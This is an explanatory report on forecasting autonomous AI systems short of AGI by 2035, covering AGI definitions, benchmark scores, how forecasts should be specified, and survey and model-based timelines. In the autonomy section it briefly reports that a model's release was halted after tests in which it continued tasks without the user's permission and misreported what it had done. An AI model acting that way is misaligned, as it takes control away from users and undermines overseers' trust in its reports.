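# Forecasting the AI systems of 2035: autonomous problem-solvers short of general intelligence

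## What kind of AI system is being forecast?

An autonomous problem-solver short of general intelligence is a type of AI system that may exist by 2035. It would reason across many fields, work with text, images, speech and simulations, and solve problems from start to finish without a person directing each step. It would fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work.

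Such a system would be an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. A chatbot that answers one question is barely an agent, but the same model becomes one when someone gives it a web browser and a budget and asks it to arrange a trip. Autonomy is how much of a task a system completes without human intervention or correction. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Forecasters also rely heavily on the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human.

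Capability, generality and autonomy are separate properties, though people often conflate them. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. A thermostat runs for years without supervision but is neither general nor capable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes AGI as combining high levels of all three properties, which so far only humans do.

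### Short of what?

The term AGI has no settled meaning. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

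Forecasting a system "short of AGI" is difficult because researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models already qualified, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On that view, a system short of AGI in 2035 would have to be less capable than one from 2023. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn. By his standard, a machine that outperformed every living expert could still fall short if it needed that much data.

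In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of the apparent disagreement over AGI dates to differing definitions, but note that people with the same definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and finds that those that most readily support a claim that AGI has arrived specify the standard of comparison poorly. Two definitions specify it better than most, and they differ from each other in useful ways.

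### Performance, generality and autonomy

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems on a grid whose rows are levels of performance. An Emerging system equals or somewhat beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of fluent writers.

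The table's two columns sort systems by generality. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table classes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and Superhuman, and ChatGPT in 2023 as general and Emerging.

Morris and colleagues think the "Competent AGI" category best matches most earlier definitions of AGI. A system qualifies if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It does not have to do physical work or be deployed.

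The grid has no list of tasks or pass mark, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the necessary share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent and still fail at many things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism of the grid's division of generality into two columns. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses graded levels instead. A forecast about systems that are broad but not fully general needs those intermediate levels.

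Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 (no AI) to 5. At Level 1, a person controls the task and hands routine parts to the AI. At Level 2, the AI does substantial work when someone asks for it, and at Level 3, the two collaborate as equals. At Level 4, the AI leads while a person gives guidance, and at Level 5, it acts alone. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose the level and may sensibly choose a low one for a very capable system.

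In 2023 Morris and colleagues guessed that Level 5 autonomy would probably not arrive before Exceptional AGI, or something beyond it. The hypothetical system of 2035 would instead be highly autonomous before it was general. Their framework allows for this, because they expected general systems to develop unevenly and to be given more autonomy on the tasks that suit them. Calling a system "highly autonomous" therefore means little unless the tasks are specified.

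A system may also act alone before anyone should trust it to. Morris and colleagues intend Level 5 to include knowing when to consult a human. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done.

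### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, specify much of what the grid leaves open. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive ability. To make that measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. They also specified tasks for each ability, many of them adapted from tests for people.

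| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

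This is an uneven, or "jagged", capability profile, in which a system does well on some tasks and poorly on others that humans find no harder. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, so it could not, for example, learn a colleague's name one day and remember it the next.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) goes through the lost points one by one. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. On a benchmark that asks whether the events in a video are physically plausible, the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of a set of very specific factual questions. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of these gaps, but thought memory storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the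 end of 2030.

The ten separate scores deserve more attention than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting them equally is a choice, and a simple sum lets a high score in one area offset a zero in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that penalize imbalance, which bring GPT-5 down to about 24%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give it zero.

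No later model has an official score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old, so 57% is a poor guide to systems at the end of 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, a comparison of definitions from early 2026, Todd expected the newer GPT-5.4 to do better when run inside agent software, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. Evidence from a different method suggests that abilities remained uneven after GPT-5. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several systems, including two Gemini 3 models. Language and memory for facts were among the strongest, while action planning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest.

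Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that earlier efforts, including the ten-ability test, lack robust comparisons with people. They propose ranking each system against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, using their own list of ten faculties. So far they have published only hypothetical profiles.

Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on what to test. A model with no lasting memory can reread a very long transcript every time, and a model with unreliable recall can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use.

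The software around a model can greatly change its test score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software, and the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. For a forecast about finished work, testing the whole system seems right, since it doesn't matter to a client which part of the system stores the memory. But workarounds like this adapter become less effective as jobs grow longer, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

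### One system, two verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which they describe as a form of amnesia. Suppose this system gets full marks on the other nine abilities, and matches the median skilled accountant, programmer or translator on 95% of a list of cognitive tasks that testers have agreed on. The remaining 5% would require memory that lasts for weeks.

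This system is not AGI under the ten-ability definition, because it scores 90 points and the threshold is 100. It would also miss Khoja's looser threshold of 95%, since a zero in one ability caps the total at 90.

The amnesiac system has a good claim to be Competent AGI on the Levels framework, which requires most cognitive tasks, because it can do 95% of them. But Morris and colleagues also make learning a prerequisite for generality. The system can learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon and play it well, but it loses the skill by the next morning. The framework has no rule on how long a new skill must last, so whether the system counts as AGI depends on whether learning within a session is enough.

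A system could also be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but fall short of Competent AGI. Their definition deliberately leaves out specialized know-how. A system with all 100 points has the general abilities of a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults cannot audit a bank or design a bridge. Competent AGI requires comparing the system with people who do audit banks.

### The region between

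The 2035 system fits roughly in the general column of the Levels grid. It performs at or above the Competent level on a large share of tasks, but below it on too many others to count as Competent AGI. People let it work at autonomy Level 4 or 5 on the jobs it does best. On the ten-ability scale, its total score is high, but it scores very low on at least one ability. Large expert surveys define AGI more strictly, as machines that outperform humans at every task, so a system could meet both the Levels and ten-ability definitions and still fall short of the surveys' definition.

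The system might fall short of general intelligence because it lacks an ability, such as judging how objects in a scene will move. It could equally be too unreliable, where reliability is the share of attempts at a given kind of task that succeed. An 80% success rate may be good on a test but would be disastrous in payroll. Neither definition measures reliability separately, although Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce very different results on repeated tries, especially on tasks with many steps. Or the system might not learn from experience, and so get little better at a job over time. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in an April 2026 interview that continuous learning, memory and consistency were among the unsolved problems. Tom's Guide cites the interview in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

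### The starting point in December 2026

Public systems are already at the edge of this region. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026; by September GPT-6 Astra had the scores given above. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer. He rated an economics study it produced above what he expects of second-year doctoral students, but the study was 182 pages long because the model kept adding analyses and never cut any. Fully independent work is still rarer than the benchmark scores might suggest. The evaluator METR spent almost three months reviewing Anthropic's internal data, and staff there said that research advances mainly with AI assistance. Fully autonomous contributions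 were not yet the main source of progress, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

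## What must a forecast of such a system specify?

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, which is the rule that decides whether it came true. "By 2035 AI will solve problems autonomously across domains" doesn't have one. An enthusiast could say it is already true because agents finish some programming jobs unaided, while a skeptic could deny it in any year by finding a problem that AI handles badly. A good rule covers eleven things, and even the best-known published forecasts leave some of them out.

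### Tasks, success and help

"Problems across domains" might mean exam questions or paid client work, and AI does not do equally well on both. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, includes a guess that the engineering jobs an agent can handle inside an AI company are about half as long as the tasks it can handle on METR's software benchmark. So a forecaster has to specify the pool of tasks and how they will be drawn from it. A random draw is safest, because anyone choosing tasks by hand can favor those that suit the system.

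A forecast of a benchmark score must also specify the benchmark's version or a rule for handling updates, because the pool of problems can change. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey of AI experts, economists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late 2025 predictions of the best score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new problems. A score of 80% on one year's problems may be a different achievement from 80% on another's.

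A forecast about systems that combine vision, speech and simulation should also list what the system receives and what it must produce. Reading a typed brief and returning text is easier than listening to a site meeting, studying the drawings and running a structural simulation.

The forecaster should also specify a success rate. Saying that a system "can do" a job is too vague, because an agent that finishes half its jobs is a very different product from one that finishes 99% of them. The number of tries should be stated too, since counting the best of ten tries will produce a higher score than a single try.

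A forecast that a system will work "autonomously" must state how much human help is allowed. Answering a question about the client's preferences is less help than spotting a mistake and sending the work back. Redwood Research's definition of full automation of AI research allows people to settle an occasional trade-off between priorities, as long as this doesn't delay the work much. That seems reasonable, because good human employees ask questions too, but a strict forecast would forbid people from correcting the system's work.

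### Cost, time and the human yardstick

A forecast should specify the cost of a finished job, including failed attempts, because a system can attempt a job a hundred times if someone pays for it. If each attempt costs twice what a person charges and one in three succeeds, a finished job costs on average six times the human price, plus the cost of checking which attempt succeeded.

A task's length can mean the time a person would need or the time the AI would need, and the two are easy to confuse. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described a future AI that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Redwood Research could not tell which meaning he intended. Amodei also expected the AI to work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so a week of its work would equal between ten weeks and nearly two years of a person's.

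A forecast that says "better than a human" must also specify which human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, used the median person paid to do the task in 2019. Fixing the date is sensible because workers who use AI tools may get better at their jobs, which would raise an undated standard. But the definition also counted what machines could do collectively, so a thousand narrow programs could together have met it. A forecast about one broad system has to rule that out.

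### Which system, by when, and how likely

AI companies have systems they have not released, so a forecaster must say whether those count. A forecast can even be about what could be built, whether or not anyone builds it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Checking the answers requires judging what a lab could have done.

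Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside a company, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, although software spreads much faster than wiring.

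A forecast should give an exact date, because "by 2035" could mean by the first day of the year or the last. It should also state the probability as a number, because "will", "expect" and "could" mean different things to different readers.

A forecast must also specify any conditions it depends on. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met, such as no war over chip supplies. Sarma and colleagues would like more of these, because a government can't tell from an unconditional 20% chance whether its own choices would change the odds. But if the condition isn't met, nobody learns whether the forecaster was any good.

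Finally, somebody has to decide the result, preferably somebody the forecaster names in advance.

### One survey, two dates

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked one random subset when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another subset when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labor, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

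An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. The survey questions about tasks and occupations both asked what would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and both excluded work such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. Yet the forecast dates are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

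Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations produced such different dates. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon may make automation feel further away. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when they thought about occupations, or mistakenly forecast adoption instead of feasibility. The two dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, are much closer together than those for a 50% chance.

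The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half got fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed periods. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight to arrive at 2047. Fixed probabilities alone would have given about 2040, and fixed periods alone about 2057. A question about 2035 naturally fixes the period, and that format has repeatedly produced later dates, though nobody knows which format is more accurate.

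Definitions also change when people retell results. At one point Sarma and colleagues describe the event behind the 2047 date as machines carrying out most professions as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey and sets a much lower bar than the actual definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

### LEAP's question about AGI

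LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a question about AGI that specifies more of the fields than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such professionals do.

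| Question | Work covered | Human comparison | Cost | What has to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task in 2019 | No limit in the definition | Machines collectively |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | Unaided machines |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | Unaided machines |
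| LEAP, eighth wave | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, 2025 performance | Up to five times human labor | A commercially available system |

The word "every" makes this a hard test. A system that outperformed nine-tenths of professionals in all occupations except court interpreting would fail it. The 10% allowance for tasks is more lenient, and the published definition has no rule for counting tasks. If a tax adviser does twenty kinds of task and the AI is better at eighteen, counting by kind gives 90%, even if the other two fill half the adviser's week.

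The cost limit is lenient too. A system that cost four times as much as a human would qualify, though few employers would want it and it would fail both definitions that Grace and colleagues used. The definition also sets no success rate, no limit on human help and no deadline for finishing a job. "Outperform" might cover a system that does better on average but ruins one job in fifty, or one whose work somebody has to check.

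Nobody is likely to test every non-physical occupation, so LEAP relies on a vote. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. Because the year is conditional on the panel agreeing, someone who gave the experts' median answers, 80% and 2050, thinks there is only a 40% chance that the panel will have recognized AGI by 2050. The panel could also reach agreement well after such a system first exists.

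A footnote in the same article paraphrases the definition as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Readers who saw only the footnote would have the wrong event in mind, because top human performance is well above the 90th percentile, and "the vast majority" of tasks overall is a looser requirement than 90% of tasks in every occupation.

A plainer question in the same wave was when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. METR's benchmark supplies the tasks and the measurements, which leaves little to dispute, but the answer covers only software. Checkable questions generally have this problem. Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction platforms have to narrow AGI to something they can verify, and that narrower targets are easier to hit, which probably makes the platforms'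 dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

### A share of votes or a probability?

LEAP also used a vote in its first wave, in mid-2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each description as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although the question had asked for a share of votes rather than a probability.

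In November 2025, critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Ana is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", while Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that everybody will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. LEAP scored answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the results they expect, so both should write 30%. Yet Ana is certain that "rapid" will lose the vote, and Ben gives it a 30% chance of winning. Under a score based on absolute error, Ben should write zero. Few panelists probably worked this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

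The institute's staff asked panelists to predict a vote because they can score its result. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct answer to "how likely is rapid progress?" That is a fair defense of the question, but not of how the institute first reported the answers. It has since corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". One critic suggested also asking panelists for their own probabilities, which would add only a little work.

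Another complaint was that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario described still had to choose it, because it was the slowest option. In that scenario, AI could complete roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Institute staff replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Each scenario also combined software, science, novels and robots, which makes it a poor fit for a system with uneven capabilities. Such a system might match the rapid scenario in software and the slow one in housework.

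A survey of economists that the institute began in October 2025 worded the question better. It asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, so the answers were real probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the economists' averages as 47% for moderate progress and 14% for rapid, but again omits the panel, describing these figures as the chance that each scenario would most closely match the world in 2030. This matters less than the earlier slip, because the two probabilities differ only to the extent that economists expect the panel to get it wrong.

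### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. There is no obvious way to check whether a machine is as clever as a Nobel laureate. Redwood Research therefore turned the description into work that such a system could take over:

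- It could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most relevant scientific fields, it could do nearly all the research work at a given company or lab that people can do remotely.
- It could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

The prediction fails if AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, which is a generous reading of "early 2027". This rule gives a clear test for failure but none for success, so people would still argue about whether a system that could automate AI research and little else had made the prediction true.

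Redwood Research had to infer the probability of Anthropic's forecast from statements that differed in confidence, and settled on about 50%. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in a blog post but "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" in its formal submission to the White House, and Amodei's original essay was more cautious still. Well-calibrated forecasts made at 50% are wrong half the time, so one miss would be weak evidence of poor calibration.

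Anthropic had not promised to release the system, and its own staff would be the first to know whether AI had taken over their research. Redwood Research expected public evidence to follow quickly, but a forecast about internal systems needs some arrangement for outsiders to check whether it came true.

Redwood Research worked backward to earlier checkpoints so that the prediction could be tested before mid-2027. If powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027, agents inside Anthropic should be able to complete most day-long engineering tasks by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June, and virtually all research engineering by December. Redwood Research itself thought powerful AI by early 2027 was only about 6% likely, and expected December 2026 to look like the March checkpoint. METR found that research at Anthropic still advances mainly with AI assistance, which suggests that the company will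 miss the December checkpoint. But Anthropic never endorsed these dates, so a miss would count against Redwood Research's reconstruction as well as the original prediction.

Checkpoints also need a good measure. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research thought the share of code was a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff reported speedups of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

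### A worked specification

A forecast of a system short of AGI needs a twelfth field, an upper limit on the system's capabilities. Without one, the forecast would count as correct even if full AGI arrived. The version below replaces the sentence about solving problems across domains. Another forecaster could choose different thresholds, and the probabilities are placeholders.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
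| Tasks | 2,000 jobs, 200 from each of ten occupations. A public lottery in January 2036 picks the occupations from a 2026 list of mainly non-physical ones, and then the jobs from a sealed archive. Each job took a professional 8 to 40 hours between 2015 and 2022, and nobody has published it. |
| Inputs and outputs | The client's original files, including images, recordings and simulation models. The system delivers what the professional delivered, in the same format. |
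| Success rate | At least 160 of the 200 jobs in at least eight of the ten occupations, with one attempt per job. |
| Human help | A written brief and factual answers to at most three questions. Nobody corrects the work. |
| Cost and elapsed time | No more than the professional's fee, adjusted for inflation, and no longer than the professional took from brief to delivery. |
| Human comparison | The professional who did the job. Three experienced practitioners grade both versions without knowing which is which. The system succeeds if two of them would accept its work unchanged. If they reject the professional's version, another job replaces it. |
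| Public or internal | One system, the same for all ten occupations, on public sale. |
| Date | On sale by December 31, 2035. |
| Upper limit | No public system scores 95 or more on the 2025 version of the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues. |
| Probability | 20% that some system exceeds the upper limit, 50% that none does but at least one passes the work test, 30% for neither. |
| Conditions | The forecast lapses if a law or treaty bans the sale of more capable systems for over a year before the deadline. |
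| Who decides | A testing body with no financial ties to AI companies, which the forecaster names at the outset along with a substitute. It publishes the result by June 30, 2036. |

Testing a system on more jobs per occupation makes it less likely to pass by luck. With 50 jobs and a pass mark of 40, a system whose true success rate was 75% would pass in about one occupation in four. With 200 jobs and a pass mark of 160, it would pass in about one in seventeen.

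Choosing jobs for the archive involves a trade-off. Most professionals had no capable AI assistant before 2023, so jobs from 2015 to 2022 show what people could do without one. But somebody has to collect them soon and keep them away from AI companies for a decade, and some of the work will look dated by 2035. Newer jobs would be more relevant, but the human results used for comparison would then include work done with AI.

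The upper limit of 95 is Khoja's looser threshold, so the amnesiac system described earlier would stay below it. That system might well pass the work test, since a job of 40 hours or less may not require memories that last for weeks.

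## How likely is AI to fall short of general intelligence in 2035?

A forecast about systems short of AGI in 2035 applies only if nobody has built AGI by then. If somebody had, weaker and cheaper systems would probably still be on sale, but they would no longer be the most advanced AI. Published estimates imply that the chance of reaching the end of 2035 without AGI is anywhere from less than 35% to about 85%. The range is wide partly because forecasters define AGI differently and partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

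### What LEAP's panel expects

Panelists forecast by whatever reasoning they like, and the organizers report the median. In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that the panel will recognize AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

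Multiplying the two probabilities (0.8 × 0.25) gives about a 20% chance of AGI, as LEAP defines it, by the end of 2039. If the 25% is spread evenly from May 2026 to the end of 2039, about 18 points of it fall before the end of 2035. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.18 gives about a 14% chance of AGI by then, and roughly an 86% chance that AI will still fall short of it.

Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2039, if it does come before 2100, at 5%, 25% and 60%. The medians, 80% and 25%, multiply to 20%. But if the panelist who said 50% also said 25%, the one who said 80% also said 60%, and the one who said 95% also said 5%, their individual chances of AGI by 2039 are 12.5%, 48% and about 5%, with a median of 12.5%. Pairing the same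 numbers differently can give a median of about 24%.

The panel's dates may also be too late. Its agreement could lag behind the technology, and Sarma and colleagues mention a pattern in old predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The year 2050 fits that pattern, since it was 24 years away in 2026.

The survey is also seven months old, a long time in this field. The experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. The panelists do change their views, but only slightly. When the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters, twice in nine months, to rate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06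 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an explicit simulation of AI development. The project is the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and its model tracks a series of milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
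- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is the closest match to LEAP's AGI. TED-AI has a higher standard of performance, since LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional, but LEAP adds requirements on cost and availability.

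In the model, more computing power and better software make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the research that improves the software. The modelers also have to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would be. Since August 2026 they have done this in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from the leading AI developer's revenue, and from coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies). Each forecaster chooses the parameters and weights the three estimates.

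The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, and its simplified version of that method uses three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually has the earliest dates in the group, guessed in August that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would mark an Automated Coder. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

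The result depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in spring 2026. Starting from that figure, the calculation has the Automated Coder arriving around September 2027. A METR study had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation needs almost nine doublings and gives a date of spring 2030.

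All three methods gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs for each method and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing beliefs. Another of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that AI will not even have taken over coding by then.

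### The November update

METR's review of Anthropic's internal data cast doubt on these forecasts. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied a less than 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

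They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. All of them now think this milestone will probably come in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

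Someone who gives TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 can give at most a 65% chance that AI will fall short of it in 2035. If they give it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, the maximum is 35%. Their estimates for 2035 should be well below these maximums, which don't include the chance that TED-AI arrives in the eight years after 2027.

The filtered result deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations because it rests on a small share of the simulations, from a model that had just made a serious mistake. Lifland and colleagues list possible explanations for the mistake but reach no firm conclusion. The extrapolations aren't independent of one another, though, since several use data about the same company, and the company's own staff reported some of that data.

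The project's forecast dates have also moved a lot. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland then moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November he expected the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but changes this large suggest that further evidence could again move the dates by years in either direction.

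Others read the same evidence more cautiously. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have made much of this change months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. In that data, the gap widened between June and October.

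### What company leaders say

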